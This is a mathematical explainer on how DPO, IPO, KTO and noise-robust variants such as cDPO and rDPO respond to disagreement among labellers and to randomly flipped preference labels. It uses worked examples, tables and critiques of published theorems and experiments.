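Suppose 100 people compare a short answer, A, with a long one, B, and give their sincere preferences: 60 prefer A and 40 prefer B. Let $p$ be the share of labels that favour A, here 0.6, and suppose A and B are the only possible responses to the prompt, so their probabilities add up to 1. We can then derive the policy that minimises each loss in a few lines of algebra.

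### DPO multiplies the reference odds

Let $u = \beta\,[h_\theta(x,A) - h_\theta(x,B)]$ be the scaled gap between the implied rewards of A and B. A label for A contributes $-\log\sigma(u)$ to the DPO loss and a label for B contributes $-\log\sigma(-u)$, so the average loss is

$$L(u) = -p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(u) - p$, which is zero when $u = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Writing out the implied rewards and taking exponentials gives

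$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by $o^{1/\beta}$, where $o$ is the odds that people prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A, $o$ is 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so if the reference policy is even between the two responses, the trained policy gives A 98.3% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and the same reference policy, it gives A 60% of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. The value of $\beta$ therefore determines whether DPO reproduces the split in opinion or comes close to majority rule.

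### IPO averages the votes

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that covers RLHF, DPO and IPO together:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution from which developers drew the compared responses. The non-decreasing function $\Psi$ determines how much each increase in a response's chance of winning adds to the objective. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the objective keeps the policy close to the reference policy, as $\beta$ does in the reward objective.

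In fact this is the reward objective, with the reward

$$g(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(P(y\succ y'))\big].$$

Its solution is therefore also the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(g(y)/\tau)$. If $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ and preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, $\Psi$ converts each preference probability into the difference between two rewards. The average $g(y)$ is then the ordinary reward minus a constant, so the optimal policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

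Azar and colleagues object that this choice of $\Psi$ can reward a small improvement on a near-certain win more than a larger improvement on an even contest. Raising the chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, although the second change affects fewer than one comparison in a hundred. IPO uses $\Psi(q) = q$ instead, which is the "identity" in its name. The reward $g(y)$ is then the Borda score of $y$ against responses drawn from $\mu$.

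Now return to A and B. If developers sample each of them half the time, A's score is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{p}{2}$, because half of its comparisons are with another copy of itself, which it wins half the time. B's score is $\tfrac34 - \tfrac{p}{2}$. The difference is $p - \tfrac12$, and it stays the same for any other mix of A and B. So IPO's optimal policy is

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p-\frac12}{\tau}\right).$$

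Developers never observe these scores, only individual labels. Azar and colleagues get round this in two steps. They first write a squared loss that is zero when the gap between two responses' implied rewards equals the difference between their scores, divided by $\tau$. They then show that replacing this difference with a single recorded label, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, changes the expected loss only by a constant. That step requires both responses in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution. Counting each record twice, once in each order, and simplifying gives the IPO loss:

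$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\right].$$

Each label therefore sets a target gap of $1/(2\tau)$ in favour of its winner. With $\tau = 0.1$, the sixty labels for A in the example set a target of +5, and the forty for B set a target of −5. A squared loss is smallest at the mean of its targets, which is 1 here, so the multiplier is $e^1 \approx 2.7$, which matches the formula. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the policy trained with IPO produces A 73% of the time.

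The table shows how much each objective multiplies the reference odds at different splits.

| Share preferring A | DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | IPO, $\tau = 0.025$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 58 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 80% | 1.0 million | 20 | 163,000 |
| 90% | 3.5 billion | 55 | 8.9 million |
| 100% | infinite | 148 | 485 million |

The contrast between 58 and 2.7 makes IPO look more cautious than it has to be, because equal values of $\beta$ and $\tau$ do not give equal amounts of regularisation. Near an even split, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is approximately $4(p-\tfrac12)$, so DPO behaves like IPO with $\tau = \beta/4$. The last column shows how close the two are at that setting for small majorities. The bottom row differs for every choice of $\tau$, because IPO's multiplier is finite there and DPO's is infinite.

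### The charge that DPO overfits unanimous labels

When every label favours A, widening the gap always lowers the DPO loss, so no finite gap minimises it. B's probability goes to zero however large $\beta$ is. Azar and colleagues conclude that the regularisation weakens as preferences become more certain and disappears when they are fully certain. IPO's regularisation still works when labels are unanimous. With an even reference policy, IPO gives A 99.3% of the time at $\tau = 0.1$, 62% at $\tau = 1$ and 51% at $\tau = 10$.

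Small samples often produce unanimous labels even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and a developer asks three of them, there is a 51% chance that all three prefer A. With $\beta = 1$ and an even reference policy, DPO's minimiser would give A 80% of the time if it were fitted to everyone's preferences, but fitted to those three labels it gives A every time. If the developer asks only one person, there is a 20% chance that the label favours B. DPO's minimiser then never gives A, while IPO's with $\tau = 1$ would give it 38% of the time.

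Azar and colleagues also explain why RLHF might suffer less from this problem than DPO, even though both have the same ideal solution. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite rewards, but in practice developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the rewards finite. This underfitting keeps the final policy closer to the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

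One of their deliberately small experiments uses three responses and three labels, one for each pair, that rank the responses consistently. Each run trained a three-parameter policy for 18,000 steps and was repeated with ten seeds. The DPO policy ended up always choosing the top response at every regularisation strength tested, while the IPO policy stayed closer to the reference policy as $\tau$ increased. With $\tau = 1$ and a uniform reference policy, the policy that minimises the IPO loss on these labels gives the three responses probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%.

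A second experiment appears to test contradictory preferences directly, but presumably only because of a misprint in the paper's list of its data. The paper lists one label for A over B and one for B over A, with a third response that nobody compared, and reports that DPO ignores the reference policy. But these two labels cancel and the third response doesn't appear in either loss, so DPO and IPO should both leave the reference policy unchanged.

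The problem may be less serious in a language model, because training approaches an infinite minimiser slowly and developers stop long before the limit. Early stopping helps only up to a point, though. IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ would stop at a log-ratio gap of 5, but at that gap DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ still gives the pair a weight of 0.38, down from 0.50 at the start.

Overfitting also does little additional harm at the default $\beta$ of 0.1. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce A or B, and 80% of people prefer A, the policy that correctly fits this split under DPO already produces A 99.9999% of the time, so moving to 100% hardly matters. Overfitting is a more serious problem for a developer who relies on a large $\beta$ to keep the policy close to the reference.

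A language model also shares its parameters across prompts, so fitting a unanimous label on one pair can conflict with fitting opposing labels on similar pairs. In that case, DPO drives the gap towards infinity only if the model can memorise each pair separately. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work. In Li's comparison on mathematics problems, IPO was not significantly better than DPO, but unanimous labels on such problems are usually right, so fitting them closely does little harm.

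IPO's bound can keep the trained policy from favouring a response that everyone prefers. Suppose the reference policy favours B by 200 to 1 but every person prefers A. With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO can multiply the odds of A over B by at most 148, so the trained policy still gives B 57% of the time. More labels make no difference, since the labels are already unanimous.

### KTO and Theorem 4.3

Theorem 4.3 in the paper by Ethayarajh and colleagues covers how KTO handles disagreement. The theorem has had three versions, and the November 2024 version contains the strongest claim for KTO. It applies to a prompt with two responses where a majority prefers A, so $p$ is above one half.

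The first half of its proof derives the DPO minimiser given above. Since the multiplier is finite, a reference policy that favours B strongly enough will outweigh it. The trained policy still gives B more often than A whenever

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} > \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the second half, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into a desirable example and an undesirable one. A is therefore desirable in a share $p$ of the comparisons and undesirable in the rest, and for B it is the other way round. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the scaled rewards of the two responses, measured from KTO's reference point. With both class weights equal to 1, the loss on a desirable example is $1-\sigma(s)$ and the loss on an undesirable one is $\sigma(s)$. Adding the four terms gives

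$$L = p\,(1-\sigma(s_A)) + (1-p)\,\sigma(s_A) + (1-p)\,(1-\sigma(s_B)) + p\,\sigma(s_B),$$

which simplifies to

$$L = 1 - (2p-1)\,\big[\sigma(s_A) - \sigma(s_B)\big].$$

Since $2p-1$ is positive, the loss falls when A's scaled reward rises and when B's falls. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that the optimal KTO policy always gives A. The size of the majority affects only the factor in front of the bracket. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and 51% of people prefer A, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would give A 60% of the time, and IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ would give it 52.5% of the time.

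### Three versions of one theorem

The conclusion has changed considerably since the paper first appeared.

| Version | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | In the worst case, the optimal policy lowers the expected value of both people | The policy does not change |
| November 2024 | The optimal policy can favour the minority's response | The optimal policy always gives the majority's response |
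| Current | The optimal policy can favour the minority's response | An update raises the relative likelihood of the majority's response |

Ethayarajh and colleagues say the theoretical claims are unchanged in the current version. That is hard to accept for this theorem, because a policy that does not change, one that always gives the majority's response and one that moves some way towards that response are three different outcomes.

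The February and November results for KTO differ partly because their set-ups differ. In the February version, two people have opposite preferences and each gives one label, so $p$ is exactly one half, a case the November version excludes. At one half, the factor $2p-1$ is zero, so the KTO loss is constant and the labels on this prompt do not move the policy. The two results are therefore compatible, although in February Ethayarajh and colleagues also wrote that KTO would change nothing "in any case".

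Even the February result depends on equal class weights. For balanced data, the same version of the paper recommends weighting desirable examples 1 to 1.33 times as heavily as undesirable ones. At 1.33, each response's desirable label outweighs its undesirable label, so KTO pushes up the probability of both responses.

The February claim about DPO holds only if there is a third response. At $p = \tfrac12$ the DPO multiplier is 1, so if A and B are the only responses, the minimiser is the reference policy and neither person is worse off. When other responses exist, the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy could halve both probabilities, move the freed probability to a response that both people dislike, and still minimise the DPO loss.

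But the same policy also minimises the KTO loss, because that loss is constant and every policy minimises it, including policies that change the ratio between A and B. The February theorem compared DPO's worst minimiser with a KTO update. KTO has no advantage when both objectives are judged by the same test. Its worst minimiser is no better than DPO's, and an update from the reference policy changes nothing under either objective, since the opposite labels cancel in DPO too.

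The current version compares DPO's minimiser with a single KTO update, which makes DPO look less responsive than it is. If the reference policy gives B 99% of the time, 60% of labels favour A, and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's minimiser raises A from 1% to 37%. B is still more likely, but DPO has moved a long way towards the majority. A DPO update from the reference policy also raises A's relative likelihood whenever most labels favour A, and KTO has the same property according to the current theorem.

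The claim about KTO is correct when A and B share all the probability, because one response can then become more likely only if the other becomes less likely. It isn't guaranteed to hold in a language model, where there are many other responses. Suppose A and B are similar, so that any change to the parameters that raises A's log-probability by 1 raises B's by 1.5. Suppose also that A is at the reference point, with a KTO factor of 0.25, and B is at a scaled reward of −2, with a factor of 0.105. The upward pull from A (0.25) is then stronger than the downward pull from B (0.105 × 1.5 ≈ 0.158). The update raises both log-probabilities, but it raises B's 1.5 times as much, so A becomes less likely relative to B. This can't happen with DPO for a small enough step on a single pair, because DPO's gradient acts directly on the gap between the two log-probabilities.

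### Why DPO can leave the minority's response on top

Bradley–Terry fits a single pair exactly unless all the labels agree, so the result for DPO is the one that maximizes the reward objective when the KL penalty outweighs the reward gap. Azar and colleagues prove more generally that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite.

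Whether this outcome is a fault depends on why the reference policy prefers B and how reliable the vote is. If the vote is six people to four and the reference policy has learned from thousands of demonstrations that answers like B are correct, a developer may well want the trained model to keep preferring B. If the 60% figure reliably describes millions of users, the same outcome looks more like a failure to reflect their preferences, and the developer can lower $\beta$. DPO cannot distinguish these cases because its minimiser depends on the proportion of labels, not their number.

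The reference odds in favor of the minority's response that are needed to override the majority depend on the split and on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, overriding a 51% majority takes odds of 1.5 to 1, a 60% majority takes 58 to 1, and an 80% majority takes about a million to one. At $\beta = 0.5$, the last two figures fall to 2.25 and 16. IPO has the same problem, and at $\tau = 0.1$ reference odds of only 2.7 to 1 override a 60% majority.

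Odds of a million to one between two whole responses are ordinary, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response with 60 extra tokens is $2^{60}$ times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's minimiser would make the longer response more likely than the shorter one only if more than 98% of people preferred it. So the theorem's condition probably holds for many real pairs. But it matters less than it seems to, because users notice whether the model tends to give long or short answers, which depends on the total probability of very many responses, rather than which of two exact 200-word strings it produces more often.

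### A gap in the proof for KTO

Both $s_A$ and $s_B$ depend on KTO's reference point, which rises as the policy moves towards A and cancels much of the gain in A's reward. The second half of the November proof leaves this out and treats $s_A$ and $s_B$ as if the policy could raise one and lower the other without limit.

The following counterexample is an original calculation, not one from the KTO paper. It uses an even reference policy, a 60% majority for A, $\beta = 2$, class weights of 1 and a reference point that moves with the policy.

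| | Policy always gives A | Policy gives A 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Implied reward of A | 0.693 | 0.642 |
| Reference point | 0.693 | 0.495 |
| $\sigma(s_A)$ | 0.500 | 0.573 |
| $\sigma(s_B)$ | 0 | 0.004 |
| KTO loss | 0.900 | 0.886 |

If a policy always gives A, its average implied reward equals A's, so A is exactly at the reference point and counts as neither a gain nor a loss. If the policy occasionally gives B, the average falls and A counts as a gain again. This lowers the training loss by more than the small probability of B raises it. The training loss is lowest when the policy gives A about 90% of the time. Because $p$ only scales the bracket, that figure is the same for every majority above one half.

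The gap has little effect at the usual settings. With a reference policy that splits evenly between A and B, the exception appears only when $\beta$ is above roughly 0.9. At the default of 0.1, a policy that always gives A has the lowest loss. This also holds if developers fix the reference point at zero. KTO updates treat the reference point as a constant, so even at $\beta = 2$ they keep pushing the policy towards A after its probability passes 90%, although the stated loss is then rising. The current version's claim about the update is unaffected, because it does not depend on the loss being lowest when the policy always gives A.

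Ethayarajh and colleagues suggested in February 2024 that intransitive preferences in public datasets might help explain KTO's good results. None of the three versions supports this, because they involve only two responses. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a dataset with only one label per pair, because no pair has contradictory labels. Disagreement then appears only between similar prompts and responses, and its effect depends on how the network generalises from one to another.

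### Majority rule and fairness

In the November 2024 version of their paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO with equal weights resolves contradictions in favour of the majority, which conflicts with many theories of fairness. They give the example of the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society arranges its inequalities to benefit its worst-off members. They add that users' preferences respond to the models they use, so wide deployment of KTO-trained models could make people's tastes more alike. They call for losses that resolve contradictions in other ways.

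The same concern applies to DPO, which at its default setting produced the answer preferred by the 60% majority 98.3% of the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard methods generally favour the majority group at the expense of minorities. Its alternative adds a description of the person's group to the prompt and minimises the worst-off group's loss. Training gives more weight to groups with a higher cumulative loss. The method works with DPO's loss or IPO's squared loss.

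Suppose the sixty people who prefer short answers form one group and the forty who prefer long answers form another. If the model could not tell the groups apart, moving towards either answer would raise the loss of the group that prefers the other, so the worst-off group's loss would be lowest if the policy kept its reference odds. If the prompt identifies the group, the policy can give short answers to one and long answers to the other, which removes most of the conflict. Ordinary DPO could do this too with the same information. The extra weight for the worst-off group helps when the model lacks the capacity to fit both groups well, or when one group has supplied much less data.

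Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on opinion data from groups around the world. Compared with methods that do not protect the worst-off group, it improved results for the worst-performing groups and reduced differences in loss between groups. They acknowledge that it can be too conservative and lower average performance. If 99 people prefer A and one prefers B, a model that cannot tell the people apart and starts from an even reference policy would give B half the time.

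## How much harm do random label flips do, and can the loss be corrected?

Papers on noisy feedback often open by stating that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. The range seems to come from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which tabulated rates from six earlier papers. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes the range to many recent studies, but the ones it cites are that paper and the same six.

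Only one of the ten entries in that table covers human judges. It puts their noise rate at 19–37% on MT-Bench, a benchmark for evaluating chatbots rather than a training set. The other nine cover language models acting as judges (15% to about 41%) and reward models (21–37%).

These figures measure disagreement with a reference judgement, such as an expert's. Disagreement equals the error rate only if the reference is always right and the question has one right answer. If two judges each make independent mistakes at rate $\varepsilon$, they disagree in a share $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ of cases, so 20–40% disagreement would mean each judge is wrong 11–28% of the time. Disagreement can also arise without any mistakes. If 77% of people sincerely prefer one summary and 23% the other, two people picked at random disagree 35% of the time, the rate Rafailov and colleagues found among their judges.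 The true flip rate in most preference datasets could therefore be well below 20%.

### What flips do to the learned preference

The standard model of label error reverses each label independently with the same probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, still use it, alongside a model in which close pairs flip more often. If a share $p$ of people prefer A to B, the share of recorded labels that favour A is

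$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

Suppose 90 out of 100 people prefer A and 20% of labels flip. Then 72 of the 90 labels for A stay correct, and 2 of the 10 labels for B flip to A. The dataset has 74 labels for A, so a true preference of 0.9 looks like 0.74.

DPO learns this shifted preference, according to Theorem 3.2 in the paper by Liang and colleagues. As with sincere disagreement, the DPO loss on a pair is smallest when $q$, the probability that A beats B under the policy's implied rewards, equals the share of labels for A, which is now $\tilde p$. The learned probability therefore differs from $p$ by $2\varepsilon\,|p-\tfrac12|$. This error is zero for an even split and largest when people are unanimous. Since $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive, flips never reverse the order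 of the two responses.

The flips don't change which response ranks higher, but they reduce the log-odds of A over B from 2.20 to 1.05, and the policy depends on the log-odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO should multiply the reference policy's odds of A over B by about 3.5 billion, but with flips it multiplies them by only about 35,000. If the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability, the flips make no practical difference. If it makes B a million times as likely as A, as it easily can when B is about twenty tokens shorter, training without flips makes A about 3,500 times as likely as B, while training with flips leaves B 29 times as likely as A.

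The theorem is exact only when a prompt has two responses. With three or more, the gap inferred from flipped labels between A and C no longer equals the sum of the inferred gaps between A and B and between B and C. In the earlier example with two true gaps of 2 and a 10% flip rate, no policy can match the recorded 80% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 89% for A over C. If the data contain each pair equally often, the DPO minimiser gives 77%, 77% and 92%.

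Liang and colleagues also prove that flips change the IPO minimiser. When everyone prefers A, the gap between the implied rewards falls from $1/(2\tau)$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$, or from 5 to 3 at $\tau = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Lowering $\tau$ corrects this, because flips shrink every difference in Borda scores by the same factor, $1-2\varepsilon$. IPO on flipped data therefore has the same minimiser as IPO on clean data with a larger $\tau$. A developer who knows that 20% of labels flip can set $\tau$ to 0.06 to get the effect of $\tau = 0.1$ on clean data. Changing $\beta$ can't correct DPO in the same way, because flips shrink large log-odds more than small ones.

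### How fast performance falls

Gao and colleagues measured the harm by adding known amounts of noise. They trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A 770-million-parameter model then wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers sorted into four pairs and labelled at noise rates from 5% to 50%. They trained the smaller model on these labels with DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, then measured how often the reward model scored its responses above those it gave before DPO training.

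At noise rates below 30%, each extra 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The paper's abstract reports the steepest fall, and Liang and colleagues repeat it without saying that it applies only above 40%, though nearly all the rates in the table are lower than that. The trained model still won more than half of the comparisons at 45% noise, but less than half at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

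The pattern was similar for summarising Reddit posts and answering users in a dialogue. At the same overall noise rate, flips with constant probability, flips concentrated on close pairs, and labels based on inaccurate scores did about the same damage.

Stronger regularisation did not help. A larger $\beta$ did not generally improve the win rate and sometimes lowered it, while a higher dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random) lowered it significantly. The result for $\beta$ is consistent with Theorem 3.2, since flips already pull the policy back towards the reference policy and a larger $\beta$ pulls it further.

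### Label smoothing

A developer who knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$ can include it in the model of the data. Let $m$ be $\beta$ times the implied reward of the recorded winner minus that of the recorded loser. The policy then predicts the recorded label with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)$, and the natural loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show how this loss leads to conservative DPO (cDPO), a method that Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so moving $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ outside the logarithm gives an upper bound on the loss:

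$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, cDPO treats each label as if 80% of people had preferred the recorded winner and 20% the loser. This is label smoothing, a common way to stop classifiers from becoming overconfident.

The original loss and its upper bound have different minimisers. The original loss is smallest when the predicted share of labels for A, after flips, equals the recorded 0.74, which happens at the true preference, $q = 0.9$. cDPO minimises the upper bound instead, so it moves the recorded share further towards one half and learns $0.8\times0.74 + 0.2\times0.26 = 0.644$, with log-odds of only 0.59. Smoothing at the true flip rate therefore takes DPO further from the true preference.

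Chowdhury and colleagues criticise both the DPO and cDPO losses as biased, because averaging either one over random flips does not give the DPO loss on clean labels. They are right, but for the original DPO loss the bias affects only the value of the loss, not the preference it learns from unlimited data. Liang and colleagues prove that cDPO has the same minimiser with and without flips only when its smoothing rate is one half, a rate at which the loss ignores the labels.

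### A loss that cancels the flips on average

Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues propose as an alternative, adapts a method for classification with noisy labels. Let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the DPO loss. The aim is a new loss $\hat\ell$ whose average over random flips equals $\ell$. If the recorded label is correct, the loss is $\hat\ell(m)$, and if it has flipped, the loss is $\hat\ell(-m)$. This must hold whichever response people prefer, so

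$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(-m) = \ell(m), \qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat\ell(-m) + \varepsilon\,\hat\ell(m) = \ell(-m).$$

To solve for $\hat\ell(m)$, multiply the left equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the right one by $\varepsilon$, then subtract. The terms in $\hat\ell(-m)$ cancel, and $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$, which gives the rDPO loss:

$$\hat\ell(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

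Substituting it back proves that it is unbiased. The average over flips is

$$\frac{\big[(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2\big]\ell(m) + \big[\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big]\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m).$$

With unlimited data, rDPO therefore has the same minimiser as DPO on clean labels. This holds for any number of responses because the correction restores the whole loss function, not just its minimum for a single pair. The table shows what a model learns about a single pair under each objective when 20% of labels flip and the developer knows the flip rate.

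| True preference | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.560 | 0.536 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.740 | 0.644 | 0.90 |
| 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.680 | 1.00 |

Since $\ell(-m) - \ell(m) = m$, both corrections amount to adding a multiple of $m$ to the DPO loss:

$$\text{cDPO: } \ell(m) + \varepsilon\,m, \qquad\qquad \text{rDPO: } \ell(m) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

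cDPO charges the policy for widening the gap in favour of the recorded winner, and rDPO rewards it. Random flips have the same effect as the cDPO charge, because they raise the average DPO loss by $\varepsilon$ times the gap in favour of the intended winner. Zhu and colleagues call the difference between the gradients with and without flips the gradient bias. For DPO with a constant flip rate, it is a steady push of strength $\varepsilon$ against the intended winner, however wide the gap already is. rDPO cancels this push, while cDPO adds to it.

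The weights on individual pairs differ by the same amounts. DPO gives a pair the weight $\sigma(-m)$. cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this weight, and rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is one third at a flip rate of 20%. rDPO does not identify which labels have flipped, so it also adds weight to pairs with wrong labels. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on most labels being correct.

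### When smoothing still helps

The extra pull in rDPO is a problem when each pair has few labels. If a share $s$ of the recorded labels favours A, rDPO fits a preference of $(s-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this reaches 1 when eight of ten labels favour A, so the loss-minimising gap is infinite. If the true preference is 0.9, at least eight of ten labels will favour A about half the time. DPO's gap becomes infinite only if all ten labels agree, which happens about 5% of the time.

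Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. A network that could memorise each pair separately would lower the rDPO loss without limit, because the rDPO weight never falls below one third, even when the policy already agrees strongly with the label. The DPO weight would fall towards zero as that agreement grew.

cDPO avoids this problem. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, it stops widening the gap when the policy's predicted preference reaches 0.8, even if every recorded label agrees. Suppose a developer has three labels for a pair whose true preference is 0.9, and 20% of labels flip. There is a 41% chance that all three favour A, in which case DPO and rDPO both fit a preference of 1 and cDPO fits 0.8, which has a finite gap. This protection is worth having even when no labels are wrong. In that role the smoothing rate is a regularisation setting, and it need not match the flip rate.

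A language model needs this protection less the more it generalises between pairs. If thousands of similar pairs share parameters, the noise in their labels partly averages out, as it would over repeated labels of a single pair, and rDPO operates closer to the conditions its proof assumes. If the model is large enough and trained for enough epochs to memorise individual pairs, smoothing is safer.

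### How much data the correction needs

Chowdhury and colleagues also bound the error of rDPO after a finite number of comparisons. With high probability, their bound on the loss in expected reward is

$$r^*(\pi^*) - r^*(\hat\pi) = O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}}{\gamma\,\beta\,(1-2\varepsilon)}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right).$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the policy that rDPO learns from $n$ comparisons, $d$ is the number of parameters, and $r^*(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a policy $\pi$ under the true reward function. The policy $\pi^*$ is the exact solution of the reward objective, and the constants $\kappa$ and $\gamma$ depend on the assumptions.

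The bound covers *log-linear* policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. This is like training only the last layer of a language model. The bound holds if the true preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the best policy is log-linear, the parameters and features are bounded, and the developer knows $\varepsilon$.

The *coverage* assumption requires the reference policy's responses to vary in every direction of the feature space. If every response it generates is formal, for example, we can't learn from any number of comparisons between them whether people prefer an informal one. The constant $\kappa$ measures how much the features can vary under other policies, relative to how much they vary under the reference policy in its least varied direction. The simple form of the bound above also requires the sampled pairs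 to cover every direction. Otherwise, the bound has an extra term that shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$.

The proof first bounds the error in the parameters. The average rDPO gradient is zero at the true parameters, so any gradient there on a finite dataset is sampling error, which scales with $\sqrt{d/n}$. The curvature of the loss determines how far this error can shift the minimum. Before the loss is divided by $1-2\varepsilon$, flips multiply its curvature by $1-2\varepsilon$ but leave the bound on the sampling error unchanged, so the minimum is less certain. The proof then uses coverage to convert the bound on parameter error into a bound on lost reward.

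| Flip rate | Error bound multiplied by | Comparisons needed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 5 | 25 |
| 45% | 10 | 100 |

The last column is $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which Chowdhury and colleagues give as roughly the factor by which flips increase the data needed. It rises steeply above a flip rate of 40%, the same range in which win rates fell fastest in Gao and colleagues' experiments. For a single pair, the column is accurate when people are evenly split and too low when they mostly agree. For example, estimating a true preference of 0.9 at a flip rate of 20% takes almost six times as many labels as it would without flips, while the column gives 2.8 times.

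If the bound is small, the learned policy earns nearly as much expected reward as $\pi^*$, assuming one reward function describes everyone. The bound doesn't measure how often people would prefer the policy's responses or how its benefits are shared among people who disagree. rDPO treats sincere disagreement as error, so with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.2, a sincere split of 80 people to 20 counts as unanimity. A developer who mistook the 20–40% range for a flip rate could therefore discard the preferences of real minorities.

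The bound is also too loose to predict how a real language model will behave. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over all the gaps that the allowed policies can produce. If scaled gaps can reach 10, $\gamma$ is about 0.00005, which multiplies the bound by about 22,000. For neural policies whose features change during training, the theorem adds a term that does not shrink to zero as the dataset grows. The reliable part of the result is how the bound depends on $\varepsilon$.

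### The original tests of rDPO

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO in 2024 on two small tasks. In the first, GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, was given the first 20 tokens of film reviews and had to continue them with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations per review, formed all six pairs and kept the pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 40% of the labels, gave rDPO the exact flip rate, and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps.

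| Method | Mean reward after 400 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SLiC (a hinge loss on pairs) | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | 0.99 | 0.99 |

rDPO fully recovered the clean-label score. The test suits it, though, because the higher-scoring response always won before the flips. The true preference on every pair was therefore 1, and an objective that never stops widening the gap loses nothing by it. At a flip rate of 40%, rDPO also starts with a weight of 2.5 on each pair, compared with 0.5 for DPO. Some of its lead after a fixed number of steps may come from larger updates, depending on how the optimiser scales gradients.

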